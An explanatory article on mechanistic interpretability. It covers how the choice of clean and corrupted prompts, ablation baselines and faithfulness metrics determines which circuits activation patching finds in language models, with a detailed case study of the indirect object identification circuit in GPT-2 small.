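# How the choice of prompts and counterfactual inputs shapes the circuits found in language models

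## What a circuit is and how prompt pairs are used to find one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by reverse-engineering its internal computations. In language models, it mainly studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow. For example, if a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the circuit for that behaviour would be the components and connections that take it from the building's name to the city's name.

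To find a circuit, researchers run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour, run it again on altered prompts, and work out which internal parts account for the difference. The result depends on the choice of prompts and alterations, so researchers can find different circuits in one model for what sounds like a single task.

### The model as a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A higher logit means a higher probability. Most current language models are transformers, and circuit research still relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack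 of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits.

Attention heads and MLP layers add information to the residual stream. An attention head takes information from the stream at one position and adds it at another, and only attention heads move information between tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which became the standard model for circuit research, has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each.

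Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components before it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) draws the edges by a simple rule. Wherever a function takes a sum as its input, f(a + b), one edge runs from a to f and another from b to f. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a small part of that graph. The best-known one, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, is for identifying a sentence's indirect object and contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

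### Activation patching

Neel Nanda's essay *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as "an enormous mass of different circuits", many of which are active on any given input. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists some of the information in the model's activations: that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a fact about a location. If a researcher deletes an attention head's output and the answer changes, the head mattered for something on that list, but the deletion doesn't show which item.

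Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with the same component's activation from a run on a similar prompt, and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. For example, the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, could be "The Colosseum is in", and the corrupted prompt, the altered version, could be "The Louvre is in".

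1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher saves the activations of its components. The top answer is "Rome".
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Louvre is in", and the top answer is "Paris".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Louvre is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes with the new value.

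If the answer in the patched run moves towards "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher repeats the patched run for every attention head and MLP layer, usually with many pairs of prompts.

To say how far the answer moved, most studies use the logit difference: the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here logit("Rome") − logit("Paris"). Writing LD for this quantity, the normalised effect of a patch is

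effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)).

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the difference to its clean value. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it from −4 to −2 has an effect of 2/8, or 0.25.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add to the residual stream, and an addition to the stream becomes approximately an addition to the logit difference. Probabilities lack this property, since the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally, so the choice of wrong answer determines which effects the measure ignores. However, a patch that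 merely damages the model will lower the logit of the wrong answer, which the corrupted run strongly favours, and the logit difference will then rise even though the patch has restored nothing.

### Noising and denoising

The patched run above is an example of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse and puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests are not symmetric. The circuit has three components, A, B and C, inside a larger network. C takes its input from A and B, and only C connects to the output.

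| How C combines A and B | Denoising has an effect at | Noising has an effect at |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | C only | A, B and C |
| OR: either is enough | A, B and C | C only |

Suppose C turns on only when A and B are both on (an AND). In the corrupted run both are off, so restoring only one of them leaves C off and the output unchanged. Someone who only denoises will conclude that C works alone. In the clean run both are on, and corrupting either one turns C off, so noising reveals all three. If C needs only one of A and B (an OR), denoising reveals all three, but noising misses A and B because corrupting one leaves the other on, which keeps C on.

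Real transformers contain both AND and OR arrangements. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND. Backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job, behave like an OR. They compensate only partly. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up about 0.7 of the loss, so disabling the original head still had a visible effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which contributions sum. It proves that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. A circuit found with just one of these methods will therefore have predictable gaps.

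Denoising a late component also brings in the effects of everything upstream, because the component's saved activation was computed from clean inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer. The head is just as necessary, but denoising it alone does nothing because the corrupted prompt has a random word in place of "Peace".

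### Ablation baselines and faithfulness

Patching one component at a time produces a list of candidate components. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep it intact, ablate (knock out) everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The values that replace the removed activations are called the ablation baseline.

Zero ablation puts in zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, since later components may depend on the usual level of an activation as a kind of constant offset, and they found the results noisy. Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over some reference set of prompts. Resample ablation puts in the activation from another prompt, normally the corrupted one, so it amounts to noising everything outside the circuit at once. For edges, Hanna and colleagues write it as a formula. The input to a component v is a sum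 over all earlier components u:

input(v) = Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ],

where i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, z(u) is the output of u in the present run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

Replacing a component's activation with a mean or resampled activation removes the information that varies across the prompts and preserves what is constant (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). If a head outputs a name, mean ablation over sentences with many different names removes the information about which name it is but preserves the information that it is a name. Circuit researchers consider this an advantage because it lets them study one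 task without also having to account for grammar. It also means that the choice of baseline partly determines what the circuit has to do.

The score from such a test is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a metric such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the model. Scores above 1 are possible, because some heads push against the correct answer and a circuit that leaves them out can outdo the model it is supposed to explain. Mueller and colleagues therefore keep two totals, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises any distance from 1. Miller and colleagues, in their tests, use a plainer ratio,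 the circuit's logit difference over the model's, with no baseline subtracted. The two versions agree only when m(∅) is zero, which is one reason not to compare faithfulness figures across papers without looking up the formula.

### Estimating the patches with gradients

Patching every edge is slow. The automated procedure ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), goes through the graph node by node, patches the connections in turn and removes those whose effect falls below a threshold. Each patch takes another run of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from gradients, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges as edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of the edge from u to v is

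(z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(v),

the change in u's output between the two prompts, times the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input (the loss here is the task metric with its sign flipped). One run on each prompt and one backward pass give this for every edge in the model.

EAP's estimates are rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). Averaged over three tasks, EAP still matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. One source of error is that the gradient can be flat at the clean prompt, which gives an important edge a score near zero. EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, five by default, and averages the gradients across the blends. Its circuits were more faithful than EAP's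 on many of the six tasks tested. On the newer MIB benchmark, a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

Both methods average each edge's score over a whole prompt set. An edge that determines the answer on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest gets a tenth of the score it would get on those prompts alone, and may be left out of the circuit. The proportion of each kind of prompt therefore weights the scores and can affect which edges are kept, even if it wasn't chosen for that purpose.

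### What a pair of prompts can locate

All these methods swap an activation from one run for its counterpart from another, or estimate the effect of doing so. If a component's output is the same in both runs, the swap does nothing, however much the model depends on that component. Patching therefore finds components that respond to the difference between two prompts and cannot detect those that handle what the prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss those that make the answer a country or register that the sentence is about political leaders. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the corrupted prompt "defines the task to a large extent", and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) contains much the same statement.

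Heimersheim and Nanda pair the prompt "The Colosseum is in", or a slightly longer version of it, with three alternatives, which shows how much the choice of alternative matters.

With "The Louvre is in", only the landmark changes. Patching can locate the components that identify the building, retrieve its city and carry that city to the end of the sentence. It is unlikely to find components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as being in English or having a city as the answer. For example, a head that raised the logits of all city names equally would have nearly the same output in both runs, and its contribution would cancel in the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

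If the counterfactual is "Il Colosseo è dentro", the landmark stays the same and the language changes. Patching can then locate where the model represents the prompt's language. It probably cannot locate where the model retrieves the city, since the model may use the same components for that in both languages, and the components found with the Louvre pair could disappear from the results. The metric also has to change, because comparing "Rome" with "Paris" no longer distinguishes the two runs, though comparing "Rome" with "Roma" might.

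The remaining contrast sets "The Colosseum is in the city of" against "The Colosseum is in the country of". The landmark and language are the same in both prompts, but the fact needed to complete the sentence differs, so patching can locate the components that select that fact. This type of model processes text from left to right, so activations cannot depend on later words. The two runs therefore have identical activations throughout "The Colosseum is in the", including at "Colosseum", and patching any of them has exactly zero effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies the same form of contrast to models that take images as well as text. The image conflicts with common knowledge about an object's colour and stays fixed, while the answer required by the prompt switches between the colour in the picture and the usual colour. The experiment targets the components that determine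 which source the answer comes from.

So one short sentence gives three sets of components, and none of them is *the* Colosseum circuit. If a component shows no effect, either the behaviour does not use it or its contribution is the same on both prompts, and results from that pair cannot distinguish these cases. A faithfulness test with the same pair cannot distinguish them either. Suppose a researcher uses the Louvre prompt both to find a circuit and to supply the activations for resample ablation. The score can be near 1 even if the circuit leaves out every component that makes the answer a city, because those components' activations on "The Louvre is in" make the answer a city equally well.

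## Indirect object identification: different corruptions pick out different heads

The effect seen in the small Colosseum examples also appears in the most studied language model circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Other researchers have since re-examined this circuit with different corrupted prompts and ablation baselines, so we can see what each choice does while the task stays the same.

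The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object (IO). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of John, the subject, and END is the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

### The prompts and the three-name corruption

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Each name, place and object is a single token, so prompts from one template line up position by position. Each template has a BABA version, in which the subject's name comes first, and an ABBA version, in which the indirect object's name comes first. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the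 subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

For the ABC corruption, Wang and colleagues kept the template but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The prompt is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so nothing marks either of the first two names as the answer. They patched in activations from ABC prompts to search for the circuit, and averaged activations over ABC prompts to get the mean-ablation values for testing it.

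Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have preserved the information that a name repeats, since every IOI prompt repeats one, and the circuit would not have needed to detect the repetition. With the ABC average, the circuit has to detect it. The circuit still doesn't have to determine that the next word should be a name, because that is true of ABC prompts too. The choice of corruption therefore determined part of what the circuit would contain before the search began.

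### Path patching and the 26 heads

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which heads directly affect which others. It changes the output of one "sender" head only in the input to certain "receivers".

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its ABC counterpart, and save the activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with every attention head frozen at its saved IOI value, except the sender, which takes its ABC value. The MLP layers recompute. Record the input that each receiver would now get.
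3. Run the IOI prompt a last time, give the receivers those recorded inputs, and let everything else compute normally.

The fall in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, measures how much the path from sender to receiver matters.

Wang et al. (2022) traced the circuit backwards from the output. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9 head 6, and so on, counting from zero), had the largest direct positive effect on the logits. These heads attend to (read from) the indirect object's position and copy the name they find. Path patching into the signal that determines where these three heads attend led to four earlier heads, and patching into those four led to still earlier ones. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

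| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the subject to the token after S1 |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and send much the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At END, read that signal from S2 and steer the name movers away from the subject |
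| Name mover | 3 | At END, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when a researcher disables the name movers |

According to Wang and colleagues, the heads together carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The negative name movers do not fit this algorithm, and a later section covers what one of them does on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers. They knocked out all three name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

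The account covers only attention heads. Knocking out all MLP layers after the first leaves the model unable to do the task, so the proposed circuit describes how heads move information when every MLP is intact.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit in three ways. The faithfulness test mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, which left the logit difference 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. Later papers quote this result as 87%. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did better on this test, with a gap of only 0.1.

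Completeness is a stricter test. If C is the circuit, M the model and F the mean logit difference, then for every set K of heads inside the circuit the quantity

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A circuit that lacks the backup heads fails this when K is the name movers, since the model recovers from their loss and the circuit can't. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class. When Wang and colleagues searched greedily for the worst K, however, the gap rose to as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference, and the sets they found mixed heads from several classes with no obvious meaning. Minimality asks that every head matter once some other set is missing, and each of the 26 then accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference. So none of the heads is idle, but the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit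 does not include.

### Changing the corruption

Heimersheim and Nanda use IOI to show that there are many ways to corrupt one sentence. Their clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

| Corruption | Names in order | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| New names, same pattern of repetition | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents which names they are |
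| Second mention of the subject becomes the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| The two names trade places throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name but not its position, which stays the same |
| One name changes so that none repeats | John, Mary, Alice | What is specific to IOI, such as the fact of repetition |
| All three names change | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

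(For the third corruption their description says that the subject and indirect object keep their roles, but in their example the roles switch. The table follows the example.)

The ABC corruption, in the last row, both changes the names and removes the repetition, so it picks out the most heads and is the least informative about what each one does. For that reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow corruptions for exploring and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

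Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. In their main experiment they replaced S2 with the indirect object's name, which is the table's second corruption and reverses the right answer. Scored by logit difference, this detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They also tried corrupting S2 with random noise, and scoring by probability or by KL divergence (a measure of how far the whole output distribution has moved). None of the six combinations of corruption and metric detected name mover 9.6 or 10.0.

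They then left S2 unchanged and replaced S1 and the indirect object with two unrelated names. Five of the six combinations now detected all three name movers, while name replacement scored by probability detected only head 9.9. The S-inhibition heads no longer appeared in the results.

The likely reason is the AND arrangement from the previous section. When only S2 changes, the corrupted sentence still contains both names, and the model only has the wrong signal about which one to avoid. Restoring the S-inhibition heads corrects that signal, and Zhang and Nanda found that restoring them together brought back the full logit difference. When S1 and the indirect object change, "Mary" is no longer in the sentence. A corrected signal can at best direct the name movers to a position that now holds a different name, so only a head whose saved output already contains "Mary" can restore the answer.

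The first experiment alone reveals the selection mechanism but very little of the copying, and a researcher who ran only the second could easily describe IOI as copying without explaining how the model chooses the name. Some of the gaps also come from the method. Zhang and Nanda call their own results far from complete, and say that finding the full circuit took path patching and much manual inspection.

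### Separating the name from its position

Wang and colleagues had already used several corruptions to work out what one class of heads, the S-inhibition heads, does. These heads might steer the name movers away from the subject by passing on the subject's name (a token signal), so that the name movers avoid that name wherever it occurs, or by passing on the position of S1 (a position signal), so that the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there. In an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals point to the same word.

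To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues altered the sentences so that one or both signals were wrong, then patched the S-inhibition heads' output from the altered sentences into runs on the original sentences. Replacing the names with random ones in the same places keeps the position signal and scrambles the token signal. Swapping S1 with the indirect object keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal, because the subject has the same name but is now in the other place. Combining such changes gives six cases, and the table shows the logit difference in each.

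| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (the indirect object's name) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

If S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal, the results are close to

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok,

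with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Both signals matter, and position matters more than twice as much.

Two prompts can share an answer and still differ in the internal variable that a researcher wants to study. In the top right cell, "John and Mary … John" and "Mary and John … John" both have the answer "Mary", so the model's outputs are almost the same and the normalised effect from the previous section would have a denominator near zero. Yet moving the S-inhibition heads' output from one prompt to the other makes the model prefer "John".

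Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the duplicate token and induction heads, which are further upstream. When they patched these heads from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it had for the S-inhibition heads. When they patched from sentences with a different subject in the same place, it fell by less than 8% as much. Corrupting only the names would have made these heads seem to contribute little.

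### Changing the ablation baseline

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit published by Wang and colleagues fixed and varied how they tested it. They list six choices in an ablation experiment: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what replacement value to use; which token positions to intervene on; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

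One problem was that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating heads. This test keeps every connection between two heads in the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose from about 87% to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They find this concerning because ablating connections best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

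Other changes also affected the score. Resample ablation from ABC prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation over ABC prompts, but while the difference was clear for nodes, it was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at positions the circuit does not use, also lowered the score. BABA prompts scored higher than ABBA prompts. The score rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the mean, and the original experiment used only about seven per template.

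The circuit's score also depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Miller and colleagues also took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher figures. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first method gives 5/5, or 100%, and the second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. Scores for single prompts ranged widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. A ratio produces such outliers when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence against the circuit. The spread among ordinary prompts is stronger evidence. The middle half of them covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average fails to match it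 on many individual sentences.

A second circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had found in 2023 in a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs, fared worse. The model is given a Python function with a list of arguments, followed by a documentation string that describes the first few in order, and must predict the next one. It is right 56% of the time. When Heimersheim and Janiak replaced the activations of the heads outside their circuit with those from another prompt, at all token positions, the circuit was right 58% of the time.

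Heimersheim and Janiak's description of the circuit specifies token positions, but when Miller and colleagues ablated accordingly, the score dropped sharply for both nodes and edges. Some of the relevant computation evidently happens at positions the description omits. With edge ablation, mean values also gave a much better score than resampled ones, so Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more or less depending on a choice that had no obvious right answer. But heads 3.0 and 3.6, which they had identified as the ones that move the answer, turned up in all six combinations of corruption and metric that Zhang and Nanda tried on the same task.

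### Does this make circuits arbitrary?

Miller and colleagues conclude from such results that a correct circuit is defined only once the researcher has chosen the prompts, the ablation and the metric.

Miller and colleagues' clearest case is a tiny transformer built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the algorithm is known exactly. The program reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". Along one edge, from the input to an attention head, the program uses only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves that information intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit does need it. The paper that introduced the ACDC algorithm had used the zero-ablation circuits as the correct answers while running search algorithms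 that rely on resampling, and reported that the algorithms fell short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the correct circuit and the search, on this model and one other compiled model, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

Here the circuit depends on the question being asked, which is fairly harmless. Once the ablation was fixed, the compiled model had one right circuit and the algorithms found it. For IOI, Miller and colleagues explain that zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that as given and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Zhang and Nanda's two corruptions can also be read as addressing different questions. They returned different heads, but all of these are among the 26, and each set is what one would expect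 from the words that were changed.

But some of the variation comes from choices unrelated to the research question, such as using seven prompts per template or averaging before dividing. Those choices are sources of measurement error. Resampling and averaging over ABC prompts are a harder case, because both are supposed to remove the same information and the scores still differ. The scores may differ because resampling also adds wrong information, as it did when Miller and colleagues tested a circuit for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance. When they resampled the entire model, it was never right, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

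### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, build a method on that distinction. Replacing a component's activation can hurt the model through deletion, which removes information about the input, or through what they call spoofing, which inserts information that is false or that clashes with the rest of the model's activations. Only deletion says anything about the component's importance. Their remedy is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

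a* = argmin over a of E[ L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x)) ],

where the average runs over the task's prompts and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions lie from the full model's. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement, as in resampling, is the average of the losses from the constants it might take, which cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses. Any extra loss from another input-independent method must therefore come from spoofing.

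For the median head or MLP layer on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. Circuits of 1,000 edges had 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than under mean ablation, and 32% lower than under patching from prompts with different names. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compares better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other baselines, an automated search found circuits with fewer edges and about 85% less loss than the hand-found circuit, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because they think a circuit from such thorough work probably contains the important components. The argument is a little circular, since whether that circuit is right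 was one of the things in dispute.

The best constant for one component depends on which others are ablated, so Li and Janson fit the constants and the circuit together. Mueller and colleagues, who use the technique in their benchmark, fit a constant for each component in advance and then search with those values. Constants that are optimal for ablating a single component may not be optimal when most of the model is ablated.

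The method still depends on the choice of prompts, because its constants come from the task's own prompts and can encode anything that is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI prompts because the average would preserve the fact that a name repeats. If a prompt set contained only BABA sentences, the subject would always come first, and constants could supply the position signal that normally comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. The optimal circuit for those prompts could then leave out both classes of head without a drop in its faithfulness score.

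## Indirect object identification: what happens when the sentences change

Every prompt that Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit contains two people's names, one of which occurs twice. Their templates vary the place, the object and the wording, but not this pattern. The algorithm they proposed, which drops the repeated name, therefore gives the right answer on all of their sentences. Other algorithms would too, so distinguishing between them requires a different kind of sentence.

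### Repeating both names

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote two prompt variants in which the indirect object's name also repeats. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the mean logit difference in GPT-2 small and in the published circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated.

| Variant | Sentence | Model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
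|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | The same, with "Mary was happy" added before "John gave" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | As DoubleIO, with "Mary sat on a bench" also added before "John gave" | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The right answer is always "Mary". In DoubleIO both names occur twice, so an algorithm that drops every repeated name has nothing left to output. In TripleIO "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so an algorithm that drops the most repeated name would answer "John".

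GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on both variants, though less strongly. A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". The published algorithm can't explain this preference. If the circuit implemented that algorithm, it should have failed on these prompts, but it did nearly as well as on ordinary prompts and much better than the full model. A circuit whose logit difference is 2.59 times the model's is not a faithful account of the model.

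Nainani and colleagues trace this to the way Wang and colleagues tested the circuit, and call the effect S2 hacking. In the original sentences, the only position with an important path through the duplicate token and induction heads was S2, the second "John", so the test mean-ablates the paths into those heads from every other position. This does no harm on the original prompts, where no other name repeats. In DoubleIO the second "Mary" is a repetition too, and the intact model detects both repetitions. In the isolated circuit, the ablation supplies the information about which name to avoid by overwriting whatever the second "Mary" would have contributed. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about "John" alone and steer the name movers away from him, and the circuit outputs "Mary".

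The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much. The same shift starts earlier, in duplicate token head 3.0, and continues through induction heads 5.5 and 5.9. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

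Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the variants, using the original path-patching method, and found exactly the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit has all 110 edges of the base circuit plus 10 that start from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit adds another 10 from the third. Edge overlap with the base circuit is 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. The new circuits reach about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively, so they match the model more closely but leave a fifth or more of its preference unexplained.

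Nainani and colleagues' conclusion that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well holds for the list of heads, but on the new sentences the published connections gave the wrong score and the published algorithm gave the wrong prediction. The inhibition heads there receive signals about both names, and the extra edges don't explain how the model chooses between them. One clue is that the order of the names matters a great deal. On DoubleIO prompts the model's logit difference averaged 2.12, but it was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did. Previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name appeared first, and Nainani and colleagues think the choice is partly made there.

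### A circuit for each prompt

Name order also turned out to matter in ordinary IOI sentences. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt, from one run of the model and with no corrupted prompt. Their method, ACC++, asks why a head attends where it does. Before normalisation, a head's attention from a destination token d to a source token s is a score

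A(d,s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s),

where x(d) and x(s) are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, one for the destination and one for the source. Each pair works as a channel through which earlier components can affect the head's attention. The tracing then goes backwards from the answer:

1. Find the components that directly affect the logit of the correct name.
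2. For each attention head among them, measure how much every earlier component writes along each of the head's directions. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
3. Score the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after normalisation, using gradients averaged along a path, much as EAP-IG does.
4. Remove the candidates one at a time, highest score first, until the attention weight falls below 2.5/n, where n is the number of tokens the head could attend to. That is two and a half times an even share.
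5. Make the removed signals the edges of the circuit, and repeat the procedure for the heads they came from.

Removing a signal still involves a counterfactual, even without a corrupted prompt, because subtracting the signal amounts to zero ablation along one direction. The result can therefore include information that all IOI prompts share. For example, Franco and colleagues found GPT-2 small using signals that mark the two names as proper nouns. Wang and colleagues' ABC average preserves that information, so their circuit did not need to include the components that supply it.

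Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, with 100 examples of each wording in ABBA order and 100 in BABA order. They ran the prompts on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (an open research model of similar size) and Google's Gemma-2 2B, and traced a circuit for every prompt that the model answered correctly. They compared each pair of circuits by Jaccard distance, which is one minus their overlap, and clustered similar circuits.

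In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped mainly by name order (ABBA or BABA). In Pythia they grouped by wording, and name order made little difference. In Gemma they grouped weakly by both. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for IOI. They propose describing each model by "prompt families" and summarising each family by its most central circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

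Their distances support the first conclusion better than the second. In GPT-2 small, the average distance between two ABBA circuits was 0.98 times the average over all prompts, and between two BABA circuits it was 0.96 times, so circuits from different orders are only about 6% further apart than circuits from the same order. For single wordings, the ratio was 0.78 to 0.92 in Pythia and about 0.94 to 0.98 in Gemma. Circuits do vary from prompt to prompt on this measure, but in GPT-2 they vary almost as much within a family as outside it, so one circuit may not represent the rest of its family very well.

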